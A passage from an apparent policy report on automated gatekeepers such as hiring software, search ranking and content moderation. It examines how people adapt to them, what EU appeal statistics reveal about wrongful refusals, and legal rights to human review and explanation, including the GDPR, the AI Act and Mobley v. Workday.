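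One test comes close to an unanticipated case. The recruiter could set a question with an expected answer to disqualify applicants who answered badly. Asked which programming languages they knew, the applicants listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL. The expected list included Java and C# but not Rust or SQL, so the software gave one star out of four and recorded no match. Privacy International argues that a technical recruiter would have recognised a capable programmer. Talenteria says such questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or a work permit.

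This audit tested two people's CVs in free trial accounts, so it can't establish how often either platform misjudges applicants. It also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's style from that of the advertisement's vocabulary, because the AI-written CVs had both. But the scores would give applicants who learned of them an incentive to copy the employer's phrases and cut the particulars. The payroll clerk, for example, would have reason to replace the sentence explaining that the same resort rehires her every winter with words from the advertisement.

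Other work suggests that the incentive extends beyond two products. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) describes research in which applicants who used the same AI system as the employer's screening tool were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own materials. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The researchers also found simple ways to reduce it.

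### Moving a search result

Applicants who rewrite a CV know they are being judged, but a ranking can change people's behaviour without their noticing. A search engine puts the result it predicts a person wants at the top, and people click on it partly because it is there. This is a simple case of performativity, and it can be measured by moving the result and seeing how clicks change.

*An engine not a camera*, by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, did so with a Chrome browser extension. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used it during their ordinary searches. For each search, the extension randomly chose a change to the results, such as swapping the first two, and made it before the page appeared. The delay of about 40 milliseconds was too short to notice. The researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

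Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% one place lower, and about 16% two places lower. The earlier estimate of Google's power relied on a 66% loss of clicks, which combined the effect of a one-place drop with that of advertisements and shopping boxes. That figure is less certain than the effect of the simple swap because it comes from searches that made up only 3.2% of the data.

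Whichever result came first received the most clicks. If a search engine judged its ranking by clicks alone, almost any of these orders would therefore seem correct, as the online marketplace's prediction of 20 messages did. Google's ranking was not arbitrary, however, since its first choice attracted more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there.

The 85 volunteers, whom Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited personally, were not a cross-section of the public, though the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in its case against Google's shopping service. The extension also changed the arrangement of results from one search to the next, so the experiment measured immediate reactions rather than new habits. It did not record how the owners of demoted websites responded. The experiment is the best direct measurement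 here of how strongly a prediction can steer people, but it measured the effect on searchers, who had not been refused anything.

### Words that slip past a filter

Social media users whose posts may disappear adapt by disguising words, a practice they call algospeak. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) collects examples from users who fear that TikTok's software will suppress certain words. They write "le$bean" for "lesbian" and "yt" for "white", or use the tag "alphabetmafia" in place of one that mentions LGBT people. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) gives other examples, including "leg booty" for "LGBT" and "str8" for "straight".

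*Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who reword their posts because they earn a living on the platform and suppression cuts their income.

This observational evidence shows that people disguise words and that many say they do it to avoid moderation, but it doesn't show how many of their posts TikTok would have suppressed without the disguise. A creator whose video did badly may blame the filter when viewers were uninterested. Some users also choose coded spellings so that only certain people will understand them, which they might do even on a platform with no filter. The YouTube creators who removed only the word "transgender" from a title and saw their advertising return had better grounds for suspecting the filter.

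Disguising a word can make a post harder to find even when it gets the post past a filter. Someone who searches for "lesbian" may not find a post that says "le$bean", just as a company that stores "Null." with a full stop may not find Mr Null. If the platform adds the new spelling to its filter, users have to invent another.

### Are people becoming more alike?

*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a Harvard Business Review article on the experiments with analytical self-presentation, suggests that candidates offer a "potentially more homogeneous version of themselves". The claim is tentative because those experiments mainly measured averages, and an average can move while people remain just as different from one another. If three applicants rate themselves 3, 4 and 5 for a human and 4, 5 and 6 for a machine, the average rises but the spread stays the same. If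 they rate themselves 5, 6 and 7 for a human and all answer 7 for a machine, the employer can no longer tell them apart. To learn whether automated gatekeepers are making people more uniform, researchers would have to compare the spread of answers as well as the average, and then check whether any narrowing changed anything outside the assessment.

The evidence also covers only short periods. Writing 20 captions took little over an hour, and the longest gap between two rounds of the self-presentation surveys was a matter of days. Someone who plays up logic in an application may be just as intuitive as before on the first day at work. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) did find some persistence in five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI system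 chose differently, and the change persisted. However, they were teaching a system rather than seeking its approval, and a change of habit in a laboratory game is much smaller than a change of career.

To detect a lasting change, researchers would need to follow people over years and look at what they studied, which jobs they tried and what they stopped posting. Ideally, they would do this in places that introduced a gatekeeper at different times. Jharkhand's staggered introduction of the fingerprint check is a good model.

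Much of the adaptation these experiments might find would be no cause for concern. The state wanted households to link an Aadhaar number, and those that did kept their rations. An applicant who reads the advertisement carefully and spells out relevant experience also helps the employer. The payroll clerk could reasonably add a line explaining her seasonal summer work. It would be worse for her to give up that work, which she liked and was good at, because no form would accept it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to detect that kind of change.

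## What appeal records show about wrongful refusals

People whom a gatekeeper refuses can object instead of adapting. An appeal is a request for the same institution or an outside body to review a decision, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Appeals give researchers a second opinion on the same case, which most refusals lack. But people choose whether to appeal, so the overturn rate may not reflect how often refusals in general are wrong.

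### What an overturn rate can prove

Suppose a social media platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 5% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It has then acknowledged 15,000 errors, or 1.5% of all removals. Nobody has reviewed the other 950,000 removals. If they resemble the appealed ones, 30% of them were also wrong, and the platform made 300,000 errors in all.

They may not resemble the appealed ones. All three columns below would produce exactly the same appeal record.

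| | Authors of wrongly removed posts appeal more | All authors appeal equally often | Authors of wrongly removed posts appeal less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 60,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Appeals against them | 15,000 (25%) | 15,000 (5%) | 15,000 (3.75%) |
| Correct removals | 940,000 | 700,000 | 600,000 |
| Appeals against them | 35,000 (3.7%) | 35,000 (5%) | 35,000 (5.8%) |
| True rate of wrongful removal | 6% | 30% | 40% |

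Wrongful refusals could be more or less common among appealed cases than among the rest. Someone who is sure that a post broke no rule has more reason to appeal than someone who knows it did. But a spammer whose income depends on posting may appeal every removal, while an ordinary user who receives no explanation may give up.

Reversals can also be wrong. If the platform's reviewers are right nine times in ten, the 15,000 reversals would include 3,750 posts that the platform had been right to remove, and 1,250 wrongly removed posts would stay down after a failed appeal.

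Appeals are least informative about unanticipated cases. If the payroll clerk appealed and the reviewer checked only whether her longest gap exceeded six months, the reviewer would uphold the rejection and the employer would record it as correct. A low overturn rate can mean that the gatekeeper seldom makes mistakes, or that reviewers apply the gatekeeper's rule to the same facts.

### Contested decisions in the EU

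The largest body of appeal data comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. The law lets users contest a decision about their posts or accounts through a complaints system that the platform must run, or through an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversed decisions were wrong by the platforms' own later judgement. These figures do not show how many of the uncontested decisions were also wrong.

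PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time. A Commission spokesperson cited this as evidence that the law protects speech. Critics could equally cite it as evidence that the two companies wrongly removed about 5.6 million posts in six months, and both readings are reasonable.

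The reversal rate varies with the platform and with what the platform chooses to count. Kieran Maynard compiled the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. If it decided all of them, the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

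Smaller choices, such as whether to count duplicate appeals, also affect approval rates. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals and rejected 3,935. It reports an approval rate of 42% because it includes 865 duplicate appeals in the total. Without the duplicates, the rate is 47%.

Platforms' own labels are an unreliable guide to whether automated removals are overturned on appeal more often than human ones. Under the DSA, platforms send the Commission a statement of reasons for each decision. *Trading nuance for scale* describes research from 2023 which found that X claimed in these statements to moderate entirely by hand, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. A comparison based on such labels would count some automated decisions as human ones.

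### What an outside reviewer found

An outside body has less reason than a platform to defend the original decision. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that certified bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, in a count of just over 1,800 cases. The most detailed records come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several smaller services.

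A user fills in a short, free form. Staff check whether the dispute is eligible, which excludes cases about hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright, among others. They then ask the platform for the post and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds. This test is close to this report's definition of a false refusal, but reviewers who apply it will uphold refusals that follow an overly strict policy.

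If the platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. A default decision includes no finding on whether the platform was right.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* of May 2026 covers the year to March 2026. The centre's later announcement, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), covers the year to September. The number of eligible disputes in the second column comes from EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

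| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | more than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | about 12,400 | more than 19,600 |
| Decisions after reviewing the content | 2,907 | nearly 5,000 |
| Share of these that overturned the platform | 59% | 74% |

The two periods share six months, so adding the columns would count many disputes twice.

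In the first period the centre also made 7,378 default decisions, more than twice as many as it made after a review. Counting them as reversals would suggest that the platforms had lost 88% of their cases. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) stated that more than three-quarters of some 1,500 decisions had overturned the platform, but about two-thirds of those reversals were defaults, as RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, explained. In the reviewed cases, the platforms lost roughly half.

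### Suspended accounts

Losing an account does more damage than losing a post, since the owner may also lose contacts, old photographs and income. Suspensions became the centre's most common type of dispute soon after it began accepting them in June 2025. By March 2026 people had submitted more than 14,000 suspension disputes, of which over 5,000 were eligible.

The centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35%, a lower rate than for removed posts. That figure deserves little weight because it rests on under 3% of the eligible cases, and the platforms determined which 3%, since a case could go forward only if they sent the content. They may have found the evidence most easily where the violation was plain. The problem is similar to selective labels, where the outcomes of refused applicants are hidden, because the institution under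 review controls which of its decisions others can check.

The platforms give several explanations for withholding content. According to Appeals Centre Europe, some say they cannot find it, although the user has supplied the details that the centre and the platforms agreed were sufficient. Others send the account's profile text, which is of little use, or argue that this part of the law does not cover suspensions for repeated violations. YouTube told reporters in 2025 that it could not share users' data because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to Black Belt News Network. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, but in the year to September 2026 the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

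The process can work when the centre does obtain the content. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, and the user complained in March 2025. The centre received the post in May and found that it degraded nobody from a protected group. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and cancel the penalty against the account. In a Dutch case, the centre agreed with TikTok that a post praising someone for throwing a brick into a flat had incited violence.

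Most suspended users never get that far. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the case of Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May 2026 he found that Meta had suspended the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of a business that rents equipment to queer and trans artists. Both were linked to his Facebook account, which Meta had already taken down. Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

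Ann Austin runs PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists in Hamburg. After Meta suspended its Instagram page, she paid for a subscription that promises access to human support staff. She managed to speak to someone once, but they couldn't help. Meta deactivated the account permanently a few months later, and some festivals stopped answering her messages.

These are the account holders' own versions, and no outsider has seen the posts that led to the suspensions, so the cases can't establish that Meta was wrong. Meta says it gives reasons as the law requires and suspends accounts only for persistent violations or serious safety risks. The cases do show how an appeal can fail before anyone considers its merits. Soza Martínez could not answer an accusation that nobody had described to him. His case also shows how one decision can spread to linked accounts.

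Appeals may now be automated too. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI systems would take over more of its moderation, but that people would keep a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account deactivation. Ströbele Romero asked whether a human reviews every such appeal, and how an appeal could succeed if the system that made the mistake also judged the complaint. Meta did not answer. If the same model makes the original decision and reviews the appeal using the same information, it will usually reach the same result, and the overturn rate will fall even though its decisions haven't improved.

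### Posts that platforms should have removed

The centre overturned platforms' decisions 59% of the time. Most of these reversals did not restore anything, because they concerned posts that the platform had left up after somebody reported them.

In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed about 590 removals and overturned 52% of them. It also reviewed more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up and overturned 63%. In about 1,350 of the 1,714 reversals after review, the centre found that the platform had been too lenient. In only around 350, or one in five, it found that the platform had wrongly removed a post or suspended an account.

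One of those 350 involved a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed a picture in which the photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta put it back in March 2026, about three months after the complaint. Meta's rules already covered this kind of picture, so the removal was probably an ordinary error. The centre's November announcement also mentions satire that automated systems had removed. Satire is a better candidate for an unanticipated case, because it can repeat the words of a forbidden post to mock them.

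The overall overturn rate also depends on who sends in disputes. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Such groups search for posts they believe break the rules. Their success shows that platforms leave up a good deal of hate speech, especially in smaller languages such as Slovak, but a less selective group would have won less often against the same platforms.

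The rise from 59% to 74% is hard to interpret for the same reason. The centre began accepting disputes about fraud in December 2025, and in the year to September 2026 it found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left up a suspected scam. Excluding about 1,000 of these cases would still leave the overall rate at roughly 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise. Other changes in the mix of cases could explain more of it. The platforms may also have become worse at applying their rules, but the overturn rate alone is not enough to establish that.

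If a platform responded to the scam figures by removing posts on weaker suspicion, it would also remove more honest posts about investments. Its overturn rate might still fall, because the centre receives more complaints about posts left up than about posts removed.

### Who should pay for an appeal

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) write in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and that the platforms pay for each case whoever wins. They think this encourages a large number of disputes at the expense of quality.

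A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec influenced the design of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and the platform's decisions became more accurate when users could take complaints to an outside body. In the game, that body's decisions were binding, and users had to pay a fee that they got back only if they won. The final law made the decisions non-binding and the fee optional.

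Competition then removed the fee, because users can choose among several bodies and one that charges will lose cases to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it, an Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026.

A refundable fee discourages weak complaints more than strong ones. If the fee is €10, someone with an 80% chance of winning would lose €2 on average, while someone with a 10% chance would lose €9. This assumes that people can estimate their chances. Soza Martínez could not, because he didn't know what he was accused of. A fee would also raise the overturn rate by keeping weak cases out, even if platforms moderated no better.

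Sullivan and colleagues write from experience with a working group of platforms, which would benefit from fewer cases. They may still be right about incentives, because a body that earns money from every case has a reason to want more. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* confirms that such fees now fund Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, tells users that platforms will pay the costs when a decision goes against the platform. A body that earned money only from those decisions would have a direct financial reason to make them. Nobody has published a study of whether fees affect outcomes, and Sullivan and colleagues are right to ask for one.

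The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers and published in November 2026, concludes that the system is working and still developing. It identifies five problem areas: fees, disagreement over which decisions users can contest, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, and whether platforms carry out those bodies' decisions. The study makes recommendations in each area but does not judge whether any platform has broken the law.

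### A text box and three files

Meta's appeal form had no place for facts that might have changed the decision. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) sets out the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively. Users couldn't, for example, attach a document to prove that a page belonged to them.

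Meta has now promised to change this. Under the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026), the promises are legally binding and the company has four months to carry them out. The appeal form for removed or demoted posts will have a box where users can explain their case and will accept up to three files as evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Other commitments address the opposite error, leaving illegal posts up, by making those posts easier to report.

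A text box could matter a great deal to someone with an unanticipated case. A photographer could explain that a picture is from a medical exhibition, and a person with two accounts could explain why they have both. The explanation helps only if whoever or whatever reads it can act on it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has recorded more than 360 complaints of online censorship in EU countries in 2026. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions, which the commitments do not appear to include. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that by accepting the commitments it had not found that Meta complies with all relevant rules.

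### The people missing from the record

To appeal, a person has to know about the decision, know they can appeal it and think it worth the trouble. If a platform quietly shows a user's post to fewer people, the user may never notice. The YouTube creators who changed a video's title to recover its advertising, and the TikTok users who write "le$bean", avoid a filter without appealing, so appeal records don't include their cases.

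Knowledge of the outside bodies seems uneven. Belgium and Slovakia are among the five countries that send Appeals Centre Europe the most eligible disputes per head, and each is home to an advocacy group that files in bulk. Platforms could tell every affected user about the bodies, but some have been slow to do so. A network of the bodies asked TikTok for clearer notices in July 2025. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of that year, but it had not answered a December reminder by the time of the May 2026 report.

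Winning does not guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions are not binding. The centre has sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three advocacy groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Those disputes were about posts that platforms had left up, so they don't show how often platforms restore posts and accounts. The centre says it still lacks consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions overall.

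Carrying out a decision corrects only one case. To prevent the next error, the platform would also have to find out why its system failed and change the policy, the threshold or the training data. Almost 50 million reversals could help with this, but a classifier retrained on them without adjustment would learn most about the kinds of people who appeal. It would learn nothing from default decisions, because nobody examined the posts. The centre rules on individual disputes without commenting on policy in general, so the platform has to work out whether a lost case was a mistake in applying the rule or a gap in the rule itself. A fall in repeated reversals of the same kind would be a better sign that platforms are doing this than overturn rates, which cannot show it.

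A platform could estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone had appealed them. If reviewers checked 1,000 removals and found 60 mistakes, the error rate would probably be between 4.5% and 7.5%, which would rule out the 30% and 40% in the earlier table. The reviewers would need to be very accurate. If they were right only 90% of the time, a sample with 60 real mistakes would appear to contain about 148, most of them correct removals that the reviewers had misjudged. A second, slower review of those 148 would remove most of the false alarms. Reviewers could also record whether each remaining mistake involved a wrong fact, a misapplied rule, or a kind of post that nobody had anticipated when writing the rule.

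## Legal rights, human review and systems that decline to decide

An appeal helps someone with an unanticipated case only if the reviewer can consider facts that the first decision left out and has the authority to act on them. Legislators have tried to secure this through rights to human review and to an explanation. Engineers have designed some gatekeepers that pass doubtful cases to a person and others that show refused applicants what to change. The payroll clerk's case is a hard test of these remedies because nothing in her file is false and the software worked as its designers intended.

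### European rights to a human and to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies to fully automated credit scoring and recruitment, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). Organisations may still automate such a decision if the person consents, if a contract makes it necessary or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

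An EU employer that used software alone to reject the payroll clerk would therefore have to let her tell a human about her winters at the resort. She wouldn't need to prove that her data were wrong, which makes Article 22 better suited to unanticipated cases than most legal rights. Under guidance from European regulators, the human must also have the authority to change the decision. But Article 22 doesn't require the employer to reconsider its criteria.

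The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because an employer can ask a recruiter to approve the software's rejections and then argue that a human made them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that supplies scores can therefore fall under Article 22 even if its client sends the rejection.

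There was long a dispute over what the person may learn about the decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out, it mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not directly binding. The Court of Justice gave a fuller answer in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her only a formula would not.

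The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out how this works under Article 86. When an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it. The high-risk list includes systems for employment and for access to essential services. The right would still apply if a recruiter were involved in the decision, but it doesn't include a fresh decision.

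It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right and the rules on high-risk systems were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right appears to have applied since August. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed provisions include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An employer could reply to a request made before December 2027 that its software doesn't count as high-risk yet, and a court would have to decide whether that answer is valid.

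### Credit notices and the Workday case

American lenders must tell rejected applicants which specific factors counted against them, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) calls this one of the most developed explanation systems in the world. But applicants can't tell from the notice whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the decision.

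Credit notices help people whose records contain somebody else's debts, because American law lets them dispute the error. They help much less if someone repaid loans in Kenya for twenty years and has just moved to Ohio. The notice may list "insufficient credit history" as the reason, which is accurate for the borrower's American records. The borrower therefore has no error to dispute, and the lender is not required to consider the Kenyan loans.

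Hiring has no comparable federal notice, so rejected applicants have mostly relied on discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for recommending applicants disadvantages people because of their race, age or disability. Workday sells the software and was not his prospective employer, but Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. The court allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

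In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The standard at that stage is low, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that defendants usually ask for a stricter review after the two sides exchange evidence. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge also let claims under California law continue in June 2026.

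More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

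Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the lawsuit. Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. By the company's count, the applicants describe the same rejection or silence at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. These are one side's arguments, but they show how little a rejected applicant can find out alone, since an employer's silence looks the same whether software or a recruiter passed over the application.

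Even a complete victory for Mobley would do little for the payroll clerk, because the law does not prohibit discrimination against people with seasonal careers. If a gap rule excluded many more women than men, she might be able to challenge it as a woman, but only because sex is already a protected category. The right to be an exception, which is still only a proposal, would cover her directly.

### Explanations without evidence

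Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including hiring, credit, welfare and criminal justice. He judged that the main obstacle in 126 of them (75%, though he reports 74%) was difficulty in getting evidence, such as the data the system used, its outputs or the results of comparable cases.

| Access to evidence | Won or settled | Lost | Still open | Success rate in finished cases |
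|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and proof is easy to find for 100 of them. Lawyers take those 100 cases and win 93. They also take 11 cases without proof and win one. These success rates match Stewart's, but we still wouldn't know how the other 889 people would have done with better evidence, because no lawyer took their cases. Stewart acknowledges this selection effect and several others. For instance, judges may order disclosure because a claim is already strong, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases before a court rules.

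His classification of the cases may widen the gap further. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general, and general claims tend to lose anyway. He also did all the coding himself. Only 28 of the 168 cases had no access at all, so at least 98 of the 126 with an evidence problem had overcome it in part, though access was often expensive.

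His comparison of explanations with evidence is more suggestive. In finished cases where plaintiffs had access to evidence, they succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had explained itself well, poorly or not at all. In four cases the organisation gave a detailed explanation but the plaintiffs had no access to evidence, and all four failed. Four cases are too few to show much, and the totals differ slightly between his tables, but the reasoning is sound. An applicant who is told that her risk score was 0.73 can't use the number to check the inputs, compare herself with similar applicants or try a correction.

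The plaintiffs in all six platform cases had been able to examine the algorithms, but they still lost because Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from liability for what users post.

Stewart proposes to let refused people test the system. They would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own application. In his example, Maria, who is 58, gets a hiring score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference to a reviewer. Fraudsters could use these tests to learn what a filter detects, so in fraud detection he would allow only licensed representatives to run them.

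The payroll clerk could use the facility to enter her six winters as one continuing job. If the score rose sharply, she would know why her application had failed and could show that the result depended on how she had described the same work. She would still need a reviewer willing to conclude that the rule was never meant for people like her. If the system applied a fixed gap rule, full access to it would only confirm that seven months had been counted correctly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reads the GDPR's right to explanation broadly, to include any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made. For her, the most useful evidence would be the employer's reason for adopting the rule.

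### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the software. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, measured how much radiologists defer to automated suggestions. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

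Officials may defer to software no more than to human experts. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave about 2,850 people, 1,345 of them civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier than usual. The result is also compatible with too much deference to both.

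Field evidence from Pennsylvania is more encouraging. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records. Extra information doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge independently, since the radiologists had the images too. But a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has almost no chance of noticing what the form left out.

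Reviewers who disagree with an automated system can also be wrong. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). People hired with the test's help stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the test, but the more often they did so, the sooner their hires left. If managers had mostly been spotting good applicants whom the test underrated, those hires would have stayed longer.

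This is a serious objection to unlimited discretion, though it concerns exceptions in general. A manager might overrule a test ten times, nine times for candidates he likes and once for someone with an unusual history the test couldn't measure. The average result would be poor even if the tenth decision was excellent. An employer could let reviewers overrule the software only when they can name a relevant fact it did not have. That rule would allow an exception for the payroll clerk, because the form never asked whether the same employer kept rehiring her, but not for candidates the manager simply liked.

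### Huq's case against a general right to a human

The mixed record of human reviewers supports the legal scholar Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago, who found no justification for a general right to have a person make public bodies' decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications: that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely.

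Huq also questions the contrast between human and machine decisions. People choose what a model predicts and which data it learns from, so a demand for a human decision is really a demand for human involvement at a later stage. As an example of the harm this can do, he cites Flint, Michigan, which used a model that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes but dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. People then made the decisions themselves and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

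He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement or depend on a quality with no measurable proxy.

Calibration suits ordinary cases better than unanticipated ones. If 35% of past applicants with records like the payroll clerk's succeeded, a score of 0.35 is perfectly calibrated, and she has received what Huq's right entitles her to. She objects that she doesn't belong with those applicants, and calibration on the same columns can't establish that. The limit he places on moral judgement is more useful to her. Whether an employer should value a seasonal worker's loyalty over year-round availability is a choice about aims, which a prediction can't make. This suggests a narrower right than the one he rejects, a right to a human when an applicant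 can identify something the system could not consider.

### Systems that pass cases on

Institutions can't afford to have a person examine every case, so some use systems that abstain, which means passing uncertain cases to a person instead of deciding them. The model first estimates the probability *p* that the applicant would succeed. Its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 90% confidence. If the confidence reaches a cutoff, the system admits or refuses the applicant. Otherwise it sends the case to staff.

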